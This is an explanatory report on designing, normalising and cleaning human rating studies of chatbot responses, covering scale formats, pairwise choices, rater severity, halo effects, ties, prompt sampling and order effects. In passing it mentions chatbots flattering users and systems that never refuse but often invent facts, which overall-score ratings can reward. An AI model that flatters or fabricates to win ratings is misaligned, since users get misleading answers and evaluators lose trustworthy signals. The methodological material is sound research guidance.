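# Human ratings of large language model responses: designing, normalising and cleaning rating experiments

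## What a rating study measures and where its errors come from

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to whatever a person types. The person's message is the prompt, and the program's reply is the response. A machine can check the responses to some prompts, such as arithmetic problems. But much of what people ask chatbots for, such as a tactful letter, a summary or an explanation of a diagnosis, has no answer key, so researchers have usually asked people how good the responses are. A person who judges responses in a study is a rater, though many researchers say annotator.

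An item is whatever a rater judges at one time. It may be a single response, which the rater scores on a scale such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100 (an absolute rating), or two responses to the same prompt, of which the rater picks the better (a pairwise comparison). The responses come from one or more systems, meaning different models or different versions of one model. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 computational linguistics papers in which people judged longer machine-written texts. Of these, 26% used binary judgements such as yes or no, 22% used pairwise comparisons, 22% used Likert scales (degrees of agreement with a statement) and 21% used numeric scales. The median number of raters was three among the papers that reported it. Of the papers that described their raters, half used experts in the subject, 31% used students and 13% used the papers'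 own authors.

### Three uses for the same judgements

The simplest use of a rating study is to compare systems. A developer wants to know whether people prefer the responses of a new version of a model to those of the old one, and a buyer wants to know which of two companies' models people prefer.

Developers also use ratings as training data, so that a model produces more of the kind of response that raters scored highly. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) describes how OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's replies. The contractor reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation, writes a summary of what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of responses that ChatGPT generated for that prompt. Under one of the instruction guides, an excellent response should "understand the user's intent",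 help accurately, and be clear, natural and suitably warm in style. Other documents showed contractors training the model to flatter users less. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026).

A response can only be good or bad relative to some reading of the request, so two contractors who read the prompt differently will disagree about the response even if their standards are identical. The written summaries in the middle of the Lily procedure at least make that kind of disagreement visible.

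The third, newer use of human ratings is to check LLM judges, the language models that many researchers now use in place of human raters because human rating is slow and expensive. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, in which several people rate each item, and researchers reduce those ratings to one "gold" label and count how often the judge matches it. Mei and colleagues looked at papers from EMNLP, a large conference in the field, and found people and LLM judges rating the same qualities in 4% of papers in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025.

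Which errors matter depends on how the ratings are used. When a developer only wants to rank two systems, an error that raises both systems' scores equally does no harm. In training, it may do a lot of harm, because the model learns whatever the raters reward, including their mistakes. When human ratings are used to evaluate a model as a judge, every human error counts against a judge that got the item right. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of whether text was toxic, a question on which reasonable people disagree. The judge that ranked best under the usual gold-label method performed 34% worse than the one they selected with a method that allowed for more than one reasonable answer.

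### Controlled studies and open voting

In a controlled study, the researchers choose the prompts, recruit raters and randomly assign responses to them. In open public voting, a website accepts votes from any visitor, on questions the visitor chooses.

The best-known example of open voting is Arena, which started as the free site that its founders described in *Chatbot Arena*. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one before seeing their names. Votes cast after the names appear do not count towards Arena's rankings. Arena also shares some of its visitors' feedback with model developers, according to its *How It Works*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that the company's paid evaluation service had reached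 $100 million in annualised revenue by June.

Open voting hides the models' names and pairs them at random, as an experiment would, but nobody controls who votes or what they ask. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) object that Arena's voters select themselves, often judge after very little interaction, and give only a single vote that could mean almost anything. They work for Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, so they have a stake in the comparison, but their point about self-selection still holds.

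Their own study, HUMAINE, used Prolific to recruit 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, at £9 an hour, from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity, politics and country. Each participant talked to two unnamed models side by side for at least three turns, with every message going to both, and then compared them on four separate qualities and overall. HUMAINE had far more control over its raters than Arena has. But the participants picked their own topics, and an algorithm favoured pairings whose outcome was least certain instead of choosing them purely at random. Project Lily is also a mixture, with hired raters who choose their own tasks from a dashboard and prompts that come from real users. Because control comes in degrees, it is more useful to ask which parts of a study the researchers fixed than to sort studies into two categories.

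Open voting collects more new questions than any research team could invent. In a controlled study, several people can judge the same response, and each person can judge many responses. Without that overlap, it is very hard to tell why two ratings differ.

### The parts of a rating

A simple equation sets out what goes into one absolute rating:

rating = severity + spread × quality + taste + noise

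Quality is a property of the response, and it is what the study is meant to measure. Severity is the rater's tendency to score everything low or high, and spread is how much of the scale the rater uses. Taste is the effect of a particular rater's preferences on their rating of a particular response, as when someone who likes short answers rates a short one. Noise is whatever would change if the same person rated the same response again. The equation does not apply to some ratings, because the rater chose a score without reading the response.

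Suppose responses are rated from 0 to 100, and an average response has a quality of 0, a good one +1 and a poor one −1. A lenient rater starts from 80 and moves 10 points per unit of quality, while a strict rater starts from 55 and moves 15. Without taste or noise, the lenient rater gives the good response 90 and the poor one 70, and the strict rater gives them 70 and 40. Both raters prefer the good response, but if only the strict rater had scored the good response and only the lenient rater had scored the poor one, both responses would have scored 70. Now suppose the strict rater dislikes bulleted lists, which the good response contains, and takes off 8 points for them, but is in a generous mood and adds 3. The good response then scores 55 + 15 − 8 + 3 = 65, which is 5 points below the poor one.

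Real raters can differ in severity by this much. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative proposals by teams, four raters scored the same 148 submissions, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Their rankings of the teams were similar, though far from identical. The differences in severity didn't put any team at a disadvantage, because every rater scored every submission and so each team got the same mix of strict and lenient raters.

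Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, describe a case where reviewer severity did matter. Reviewers watched recordings of job interviews that an AI agent had conducted, and scored them between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a stricter one joined and took over roughly half of each batch. On the same batches the two differed by 0.79 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores scatter). Giving half the work to the stricter reviewer would therefore lower the average by about 0.4, even if the agent had not changed. The raw trend looked flat, but after allowing for who was scoring, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 over the whole period. LLM judges also differ in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), their severities spanned 219 points on Brazilian exam essays marked out of 1,000.

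Normalisation corrects for differences in both severity and spread by putting raters on a common scale. The most familiar method is the z-score, which expresses each rating as its distance from that rater's average, measured in that rater's standard deviations. Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of severity because a strict rater marks both responses down by the same amount, but it doesn't correct for taste, noise or carelessness.

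Averaging more ratings reduces noise. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval. People were more consistent about very good and very bad items than about those in between, which makes it harder to compare systems of similar quality. If noise has a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors are independent, the average of *n* ratings has a standard deviation of 10/√*n* points, or 5 points with four ratings and 2 points with twenty-five. Collecting more ratings from the same strict rater does not correct for that rater's strictness.

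Carelessness calls for checks and exclusion. *ProactBench* (2026) includes a small comparison of two versions of a chatbot's response, with eight online raters. Six of them preferred the second version in 80 to 100% of their items. Another preferred it in 20%, at a median of 20 seconds per item, when the researchers reckoned on at least 60 seconds to read both responses properly. They had committed themselves beforehand to dropping anyone below that limit, and without this rater the second version won 89.5% of 124 comparisons. With the rater left in, their figures work out at about 80%. It matters a great deal that the rule concerned time and came first. Had the researchers looked at the answers and removed the one person who disagreed, they might have been removing somebody with different taste. (Time is no guarantee either: a rater who passes the task to a chatbot can take as long as they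 like.)

Some disagreement between raters reflects differences in taste, which should not be corrected. In HUMAINE, a system's rank within a single age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, about twice the difference for ethnic or political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55. Neither group was mistaken, and adjusting the older participants' ratings towards the majority would make the results tidier but misrepresent what people like. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also reports substantial differences between groups of Arena's voters over which of two models is better.

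One established approach treats much of this variation as error. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, divides the variability of judgements into level noise, which is close to severity, and pattern noise, which covers judges' differing reactions to particular cases. *Precision in the Face of Noise* applies the scheme to cancer doctors, who may outline the same tumour differently. But Sibony stressed in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly that only "unwanted" variability is noise. If two doctors give different diagnoses, he said, at least one of them is wrong, but elsewhere variability may be harmless or even desirable. With chatbots, too, whether a disagreement counts as taste depends on what the researchers asked. Two raters can both be right if they disagree about whether a response is pleasant to read, but not if they disagree about whether it gives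 the correct date.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which repeating a measurement would give the same result, and validity is the extent to which the ratings measure the quality they are supposed to measure. Normalising ratings, collecting more of them and excluding careless raters mostly improve reliability, but it is easy to mistake this for an improvement in validity.

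Ratings can be highly reliable and still inaccurate. For example, fifty people without medical training might rate the factual accuracy of a smoothly written response about a medicine that gives the wrong dose, with an average score of 75 out of 100. If another fifty people without medical training rate it the next week and the average is 75 again, the ratings are highly reliable, even though a pharmacist would give the response 40.

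The average squared error equals bias² + noise², where bias is the average error and noise is the scatter around it. With a bias of 35 points and a noise of 10, one rating has an expected squared error of 1,225 + 100 = 1,325. Averaging twenty-five ratings cuts the noise term from 100 to 4 but leaves the bias term unchanged, so the total falls by only about 7%, to 1,229.

The example is invented, but the mechanism is well documented. Language models write text that is very easy to take in, and Elangovan and colleagues review psychological research in which people more readily judged such statements true. Nine of the 19 papers in their sample from leading medical journals nevertheless used impression-based rating scales to assess whether models' answers were correct and complete. Work cited in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found the same bias in preference data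 from both people and LLM judges, who gave too much weight to surface features and too little to facts.

In the equation, an error that all raters share is counted as part of "quality", so comparing raters with one another will not expose it. Finding it takes evidence from outside the ratings, such as the pharmacist or a test of what happens when people act on the response. Elangovan and colleagues mention an old experiment with computer menus in which participants preferred a two-level design, although a single-level one was much faster to use and led to fewer errors. Those preferences may have been a valid measure of what people liked, but they would have been a poor guide to which design let people work faster.

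## Choosing the question and the answer scale

If a researcher shows raters a chatbot's reply about whether two medicines are safe to take together and asks, "How good is this answer?", one rater might score its accuracy and another its tone. If their scores differ, no later calculation can show whether the raters disagreed about the reply or answered different questions.

Some researchers leave the question vague on purpose. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked raters about "quality" and did not define it, so that they would interpret it personally. That is sensible in a study of what people like, but a study of anything narrower needs a narrower question. The form of the answer (a score, a choice, a yes or no) can matter as much as the question's wording.

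### One overall score or several criteria

An overall score is quick and cheap to collect, and it lets raters weigh a response's strengths and faults as a user would. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid raters 30p to score a pair of responses overall and 60p to check a pair for specific errors. But an overall score doesn't show how raters weighed those strengths and faults. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, point out that a fluent summary with factual errors can get the same overall score as an accurate summary in clumsy prose.

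Hosking and his co-authors estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered a text's overall score. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked the errors in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while getting facts wrong or misreporting what the prompt said lowered it far less. A developer who ranks systems by overall score alone could therefore favour one that never refuses but often invents things.

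Rating each criterion separately reveals those errors. But someone then has to decide how to weigh a wrong date against clear writing, and raters have to be able to tell the criteria apart. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, Popp, Keck and colleagues gave participants definitions of ten criteria. Participants still found pairs such as readability and fluency circular and redundant, and 45% had difficulty judging whether a text was "honest", partly because honesty depends on what the author intended. If a researcher averages two overlapping criteria, whatever they share counts twice.

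Showing raters a list of errors also changes what they value. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the raters who checked for errors also gave overall scores, and these correlated more closely with the errors than the scores of raters who had never seen the list. Researchers who need both an unprompted opinion and an error count should get them from different people.

### When one trait colours every score

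Raters who score several criteria together often form a general impression and score each criterion to match it. Psychologists call this the halo effect. A rater who likes a response's confident tone may score it as more accurate and better organised than it is.

Hosking and colleagues found the effect through a check they had included mainly to detect inattentive raters. They inserted some responses that a model had written to a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. The instructions had asked raters to judge each criterion separately and had explained that correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality.

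Since instructions weren't enough, it makes sense to ask each question in a separate task. In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) had crowdworkers judge short texts that three systems had generated from structured data. When a single task asked about naturalness, informativeness and overall quality on six-point scales, naturalness and quality correlated at 0.54. When each criterion had its own task, and the people judging naturalness no longer saw the source data, the correlation fell to −0.01. Agreement between raters about quality also rose, from 0.02 to 0.41 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

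The two changes were made together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A low correlation also isn't always a good sign. The quality question mentioned fluency, so quality should have correlated somewhat with naturalness. People who could see the source data seem to have judged quality mostly by content, since quality and informativeness still correlated at 0.54 in the separate tasks.

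Using different raters for each criterion keeps the scores more independent than using different tasks does, because someone who scores only clarity has no accuracy score to bring into line with it. But if a confident tone impresses everyone, it will still raise both the clarity and the accuracy scores. Separate raters also need more reading time in total. If a response takes 60 seconds to read and each judgement takes 10, one person can score five criteria in 110 seconds, while five people scoring one criterion each need 350 seconds between them. A study without enough rater time could reserve separate raters for the most important criterion, and show them only what they need to judge it. Using an LLM judge does not avoid the problem, because Li and Chaturvedi found that most of the judges they tested gave scores for one criterion that were influenced by others.

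### Scores or choices

Pairwise comparison cancels out differences in rater severity. It is also widely thought to be easier than scoring and so to produce more agreement, a view that *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) repeats.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found that raters did not clearly agree more when they chose between two responses than when they scored each one separately. The study used 720 items from Anthropic's published preference data, each with two possible responses. Thirty-three graduate students, after an hour's training, scored single responses from 1 to 5. At a different time, they saw the same responses in pairs, picked the better one or neither, and rated the size of the difference. Two students judged each item. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.48 for the single scores and 0.43 for the graded choices. When the researchers reduced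 both to a simple preference, the figures were 0.38 for the scores and 0.40 for the choices.

The same student's scores and choices also agreed on only 60% of pairs. Most mismatches were mild, with a preference in one format and none in the other, and outright reversals made up 12%. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. They may be right, but nobody in the study answered the same question twice in the same format, so ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the disagreement.

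An older experiment helps explain where comparisons got their reputation. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) had four groups of 40 online workers judge the readability and coherence of replies from three dialogue systems in 50 conversations. One group used a six-point scale and another ranked the replies from best to worst. The other two gave each reply a number relative to a reference reply, whose own score was 100 for one group and a computed value for the other.

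Ranking's advantage over the six-point scale in this study came from removing differences in raters' severity, which normalisation can also do. When those differences counted as disagreement, agreement on readability was 0.59 with the six-point scale and 0.75 with ranking. When they were ignored, the six-point scale also reached 0.75 on readability, and on coherence it was slightly ahead of ranking, at 0.83 to 0.80.

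The fixed reference score produced the best agreement, 0.92 on coherence. However, the raters who used it hardly distinguished readability from coherence. Their scores on the two correlated at 0.79, against 0.1 on the six-point scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. Raters who all stay close to the same number will agree however little they have thought about the reply, so the reference score may have made the ratings more reliable but less valid. Both reference formats also took longer, about 43 minutes on average against 33 for the six-point scale.

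A choice between two responses doesn't show how good either one is, so if both recommend a dangerous dose, one of them still wins. Scoring a single response can show that it is bad, but a rater who sees it alone may overrate it for lack of a better one to compare it with, as *Bridging the Gap* (2023) warns. Hosking and colleagues found a reasonable compromise by showing two responses side by side and asking for a separate score for each. *HEART* (2026), a study of emotional support, instead used a five-point preference scale and asked raters to justify their preferences. A graded preference shows the size of the difference, but it reintroduces differences in how raters use the scale, because one rater's "much better" can be another's "slightly better".

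The number of pairs also grows quickly. Eight responses to one prompt make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, and twenty make 190. Popp and colleagues compared six evaluation methods, two of which were spoken comments and written comments. For the other four, listed in the table, they used eight texts by four models and estimated the cost, at €12 an hour, of a study large enough to compare the models.

| Method | Average time per participant | Participants needed | Estimated cost |
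|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating of each text | 26 minutes | 32 | €169 |
| Picking the best and worst of four texts | 38 minutes | 285 | €2,179 |
| Yes/no agreement with each criterion | 33 minutes | 382 | €2,492 |
| Comparing every pair of texts | 61 minutes | 299 | €3,673 |

By these figures, comparing pairs costs about 22 times as much as rating. Time accounts for only a factor of 2.3, and the number of participants accounts for the rest. That number depends on effect sizes estimated from only five people per method, so it deserves little trust. The interviews are more convincing. People who compared all 28 pairs found the work repetitive, and some skimmed.

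All four methods ranked GPT-4 first overall and Mistral's model last. Pairwise comparison ranked Luminous-Base, a German model, above Llama 2, while the other three methods ranked it below. With so few raters, this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Ties and "both bad"

When raters must choose between two responses, those who see no difference have to guess, which adds noise. A tie option removes the guessing, but raters differ in how readily they use it, and a tired rater can select it without reading. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study chose neither response in 20% of their judgements.

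Ties also make agreement figures hard to compare. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which human raters agreed on about 63% of items when ties counted and 81% when they did not. The higher figure is not evidence that forced choices are better, because dropping ties removes many of the hardest items, and raters choosing between two options agree by chance more often than raters choosing among three.

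Ties matter most when two systems are closely matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21.1% among such pairs on Chatbot Arena, and warns that discarding ties makes differences look easier to detect than they are. For example, if system A wins 30 of 100 comparisons, system B wins 20 and the other 50 are ties, A's win rate is 60% if ties are discarded and 55% if each tie counts as half a win for each system.

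The rater may have thought both responses were unusable in 40 of those 50 ties, and neither percentage would show it. *CoArena* (2026), which compares AI agents that operate computers, therefore records "both unacceptable" under its own label and treats it as a tie only when calculating the ranking. A researcher who does the same can report that A is slightly ahead and also that both systems failed on 40% of prompts.

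A "both good" label would also help. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes how a draw in arena-style ratings moves the two systems' scores towards each other. Two perfect answers to an easy question also produce a draw, but this is weak evidence that the systems would do equally well on a hard one.

### How many points the scale should have

Yes/no questions suit faults that are either present or absent. On another measure of agreement that allows for chance, Hosking and colleagues' raters reached 0.94 on whether a response was a refusal, but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, which takes more effort to judge. Yes/no answers don't record degree, and two of the five participants who used this format in Popp and colleagues' study asked for options such as "partly true". *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of healthcare chatbots, offered "Somewhat"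 between yes and no. Rater severity still affects yes/no answers, because a strict rater counts smaller faults as errors.

Scales with five or seven points can express degree and are short enough to label every point. An odd number of points lets undecided or lazy raters choose the middle, while an even number makes them lean one way. Studies can also mix formats. According to Dsouza and Kovatchev, Ouyang and colleagues' influential 2022 paper about training models on human preferences used a seven-point scale for overall quality and binary judgements for everything else.

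A common objection to short scales is that their averages can mislead. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) relays the argument that most statistical measures don't suit such ratings, because the points have an order but no fixed distance between them. For example, one response might get two 3s and another a 2 and a 4, so that both average 3. If raters feel that the step from 2 to 3 is twice as large as the step from 3 to 4, the second response is worse despite the equal average.

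A scale from 0 to 100 has the same weakness in principle, but its finer steps can record smaller differences. An attentive rater might give a response 74 and a deliberately degraded copy 66. On a five-point scale with 20 points to a step, both would get a 4, and the researcher couldn't tell that the rater had noticed a difference. Standard tests that compare averages, such as the t-test, also work better with many fine steps than with a few coarse ones. But the longer scale leaves more room for personal habits. One rater may use only multiples of ten, which reduces 101 possible scores to 11, while another gives only scores between 60 and 90.

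Some evidence favours finer scales. When Novikova and colleagues collected each criterion separately, agreement on quality was 0.41 on a six-point scale and 0.60 when raters could give any number relative to a reference text. But the reference text, rather than the finer scale, could have produced some of that gain, as may also have happened in Santhanam and Shaikh's study.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* by changing only the range. Twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, in sessions about a week or more apart. The reliability of the whole panel was similar on all three ranges, at 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953, but an average of twelve people is steadier than one person's score and can hide differences between the ranges. The standard formula for estimating one rater's reliability from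 a panel's gives about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single student.

On 25 items from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions, the figures were 0.899, 0.895 and 0.862 for the panel, equivalent to about 0.43, 0.42 and 0.34 for a single student. The 0 to 100 scale may have made open-ended responses harder to score consistently, though 25 items are too few to be sure. The students could use fractions on every scale, so a score out of 5 could be as fine as a score out of 100. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether coarse scores out of 5 work better or worse than fine scores out of 100.

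### What the labels should say

Hosking and colleagues labelled only the ends of their scale, with 1 as "very bad" and 5 as "very good". This is quick to read, but each rater has to decide what a 3 means, so scores can vary a lot with how severe the rater is. Labelling every point should reduce this variation, provided the labels describe something definite. In the MT-Bench instructions that Li and colleagues used, scores from 2.1 to 3.0 meant "Average", and a rater who has just read ten excellent responses will understand that word differently from one who has read ten poor ones. The meaning of a label such as "I would have to fix this before using it" is less likely to change with what the rater has just read.

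Labelling every point from 0 to 100 is impractical, but labels at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 serve much the same purpose. A drawback of detailed labels is that they impose the researcher's idea of what separates a good response from a fair one. The comparisons by Dsouza and Kovatchev, Santhanam and Shaikh, Popp and Li varied other things along with the labels, so the case for labelling every point rests more on reasoning than on their data.

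### Whether raters may look facts up

Raters who are not allowed to look anything up can only report whether a response seems true. Some studies intend to measure that impression. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* made this explicit by asking whether, going by general knowledge, the information seemed trustworthy and correct.

Raters can miss factual errors even when they are allowed to look things up, and in one study a confident tone made them miss more. Hosking and colleagues asked their error-checkers to use Wikipedia or Google. In a second experiment, the checkers reported factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary responses, while the researchers found them in 20.3% of a sample they checked carefully themselves. When a hidden instruction told the model to write assertively, the checkers reported errors in 2.2% of responses and the researchers in 24.6%. When the instruction called for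 caution, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%.

One reason may be lack of time. Raters earned 60p for checking two responses for seven kinds of error, and their median pay worked out at more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater must have spent less than three minutes on each pair, too little to verify many facts. If accuracy matters to a study, researchers should make fact-checking a separate task and pay raters for the time it takes. They should also tell raters which sources to use and how long to search, because otherwise differences in how carefully raters check will look like differences of opinion.

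### A poor question and a repaired one

The poor version is "How good is this answer?", with a scale from 1 to 5 and no labels. If the study is about usefulness, a repaired version could read:

> Imagine you sent this message. How far does the response do what you asked for?
>
> 1: Not at all. I would have to start again.
> 2: A little. I would still have to do most of the work myself.
> 3: Partly. I would have to fix something important or ask again.
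> 4: Mostly. I would make only small changes.
> 5: Fully. I could use it as it stands.
>
> Do not check the facts, because other raters will do that. Do not raise or lower your rating just because the response is long. Lower it if the response leaves out something you needed, or if you had to read things you did not need.

The question names one criterion, and the labels describe what the rater would do next. The instruction about length is there because Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer responses until the responses became repetitive. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* likewise cites work in which longer summaries were rated more informative.

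*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) gives LLM judges a simpler instruction: "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." Nobody could follow this literally, because a longer response may contain more of what the user needed. The repaired question specifies which effects of length raters should count.

Raters may still ignore it, just as Hosking's raters failed to separate relevance from factuality. A simple way to check is to include a few responses padded with extra words but no extra content, and see whether they score higher than the originals.

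## Deciding who rates what, and how many ratings to collect

Even with a well-worded question, a system can look better than it is because a lenient rater happened to score most of its responses. Researchers can guard against this by planning which prompts to use, which rater sees which response and in what order, and how many ratings to collect.

### Choosing the prompts

The results of a rating study apply only to the kind of prompts in it. Researchers who want to know how well a system serves its users should draw prompts at random from those that users send. A random sample may include very few prompts of a rare type, so researchers can take a fixed number of each type. They then have to weight each type by its share of users' prompts when they combine the results. Suppose system A wins 60% of comparisons on letters and 40% on code. With equal numbers of each, its win rate is 50%. If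 80% of users' requests are for letters and 20% are for code, its weighted win rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%.

The mix of questions can determine which system ranks first. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people scored ten systems' responses to 62 questions in six subject areas by comparing each response with an expert's answer. Claude and Gemini nearly tied for first, and each led in three areas, so a different mix of questions could easily have reversed their order.

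On many prompts two systems do about equally well, so the rater's work produces only a tie. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) proposes showing raters the prompts with the most different responses first. It estimates the difference from the probabilities each model assigned to the words of its own response. When two sizes of Google's Flan-T5 model were compared, the paper's better measure cut ties among the top-ranked fifth of prompts by 54% relative to a random order. It cut them by 22% for two sizes of another model, Dolly, but ties rose by about 1% when Flan-T5 was compared with Dolly.

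The top fifth is a biased sample, though. If A wins on 200 of 1,000 prompts, B wins on 100 and the other 700 are ties, A's win rate is 55%, counting a tie as half a win. If the 200 prompts with the most different responses contain 120 wins for A, 60 for B and 20 ties, A's win rate among them is 65%. The worse system could even come out ahead if its wins came from very different responses and the better system's wins came from small differences, such as getting a single date right. Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge that their method can under-represent prompts on which the models respond alike, and they recommend it for deciding what to rate first, not what to leave out.

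A researcher can get some of the savings without the bias by giving every prompt a known chance of selection and weighting its result by one divided by that chance. A prompt with an 80% chance then counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and a prompt with a 20% chance counts five times.

### Hiding names and shuffling positions

A rater who has heard that one company's model is the best may read its responses more generously. Hiding the systems' names takes almost no effort. Aledhari and colleagues hid them, and Arena hides them until a visitor has voted. Removing the label may not be enough, because some responses mention the system's name and regular users may recognise its style. Hiding the names from whoever decides which raters to exclude is also sensible, so that a wish for a particular result cannot influence the decision.

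In pairwise comparisons, experimenters should randomise which response appears on the left, separately for each rater and each pair. Suppose systems A and B are equally good. Raters have a real preference in 70% of pairs, split evenly between the two systems, and in the other 30% they pick the left response two times out of three. If A is always on the left, it wins 35 + 20 = 55% of comparisons, instead of the 50% it would average with random placement.

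Human raters may not favour either position on average. In data that *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) examined, with positions randomised, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. Three LLM judges favoured it, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it more than 60% of the time. But even when the human average is 50%, some raters may still favour the left response and others the right. Randomising positions makes these raters easier to spot, since someone who picks the left response in 19 of 20 randomised pairs probably isn't reading the responses.

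### Giving every rater every system equally often

With absolute ratings, the main danger is an uneven mix of strict and lenient raters across systems. In the earlier example, the lenient rater gives an average response 80 and the strict rater gives it 55. Systems A and B each produce 40 average responses. If the lenient rater scores 30 of A's and 10 of B's, and the strict rater scores the rest, A averages 73.75 and B averages 61.25. If each rater scores 20 from each system, both systems average 67.5. Balance also matters for z-scores, because they give every rater the same average regardless of which responses the rater received.

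Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested three ways of assigning work to raters. Professional translators had marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems, with three translators for every document. Riley and colleagues simulated many smaller studies by sampling these ratings, then counted how often all the statistically significant differences between systems in one study had the same direction in another.

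Assigning each translation to a rater independently gave the least stable rankings. Giving each rater equal numbers from every system made them much more stable, and having one rater judge all the systems' translations of the same document was generally better still. For English–German, this last method gave rankings roughly twice as stable as independent assignment did. It cancels the rater's severity and their reaction to the subject, such as a dislike of sports reports. But a rater who sees ten responses to one prompt will compare them, so the scores become partly relative.

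Researchers can balance other conditions in the same way. *QoNext* (2025), which studied how delays and output speed affected people's ratings of chatbot responses, spread the speeds and delays for each question evenly across participants.

The case for dividing work equally among raters is less clear-cut. Riley and colleagues recommend it because, on many platforms, the fastest workers otherwise do most of the work. In their simulations, equal shares made the English–German rankings more stable but the English–Chinese rankings less stable. The English–Chinese raters agreed closely about the systems overall but often disagreed about single documents, so a study that relied mostly on one rater gave much the same ranking whichever rater that was.

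### Why raters need to overlap

Suppose two raters have no responses in common, and the first rater's scores average 70 while the second's average 55. The second rater may be 15 points stricter, or may have received responses that were 15 points worse. Any combination of the two that adds up to 15 points fits the data equally well.

Now suppose both raters also score the same 40 responses, and the first averages 72 on them and the second 62. The second rater is therefore about 10 points stricter. If each rater's strictness stayed constant throughout, the other 5 points of the original gap reflect worse responses in the second rater's original set. If each score contains noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 10-point estimate has a standard error (its typical sampling error) of √(200/40), or about 2.2 points.

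Random assignment partly serves the same purpose, because it gives raters responses of equal quality on average, but it is less precise. If quality varies between responses with a standard deviation of 15 points, and two raters each rate 40 different random responses, the difference between their mean ratings would have a standard error of √(2 × 325/40), or about 4.0 points.

Two raters can be compared without rating the same documents if a chain of shared documents connects them through other raters. In Riley and colleagues' English–German data, raters A, B and C rated one set of documents, raters B, C and D rated the next, and so on around a circle of seven raters. The English–Chinese raters worked in two separate groups of three, with no shared documents on which to compare the groups' strictness.

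Overlap is greatest when every rater judges every response. In Aledhari and colleagues' study, each of the 47 raters scored all 620 responses, for a total of 29,140 ratings. This let the researchers attribute 9% of the variation in scores to differences between raters, 14% to the questions and 41% to the systems, with 36% left over. However, this design is a great deal of work for each rater.

### Order effects and fatigue

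People judge a response partly by what they saw just before it. A very good response can make the next one look worse, or a rater may anchor on the last score and give a similar one. A rater who has just answered "yes" several times may also feel that a "no" is due.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for these effects in ratings of machine translations. At least 15 online workers had scored each batch of 100 translations on a 100-point scale, in the same order. Mathur and colleagues put each worker's scores on a common scale and fitted this equation:

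score = b₀ + b₁ × previous score + b₂ × average score from all workers

If the previous translation had no influence, b₁ would be zero. It was 0.03 for the most reliable workers, which is small but statistically significant, and 0.19 for workers whose ratings had failed quality checks. Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a poor one. Averaging the ratings of 15 workers reduced this gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. In two yes/no tasks, by contrast, a "yes" made another "yes" less likely.

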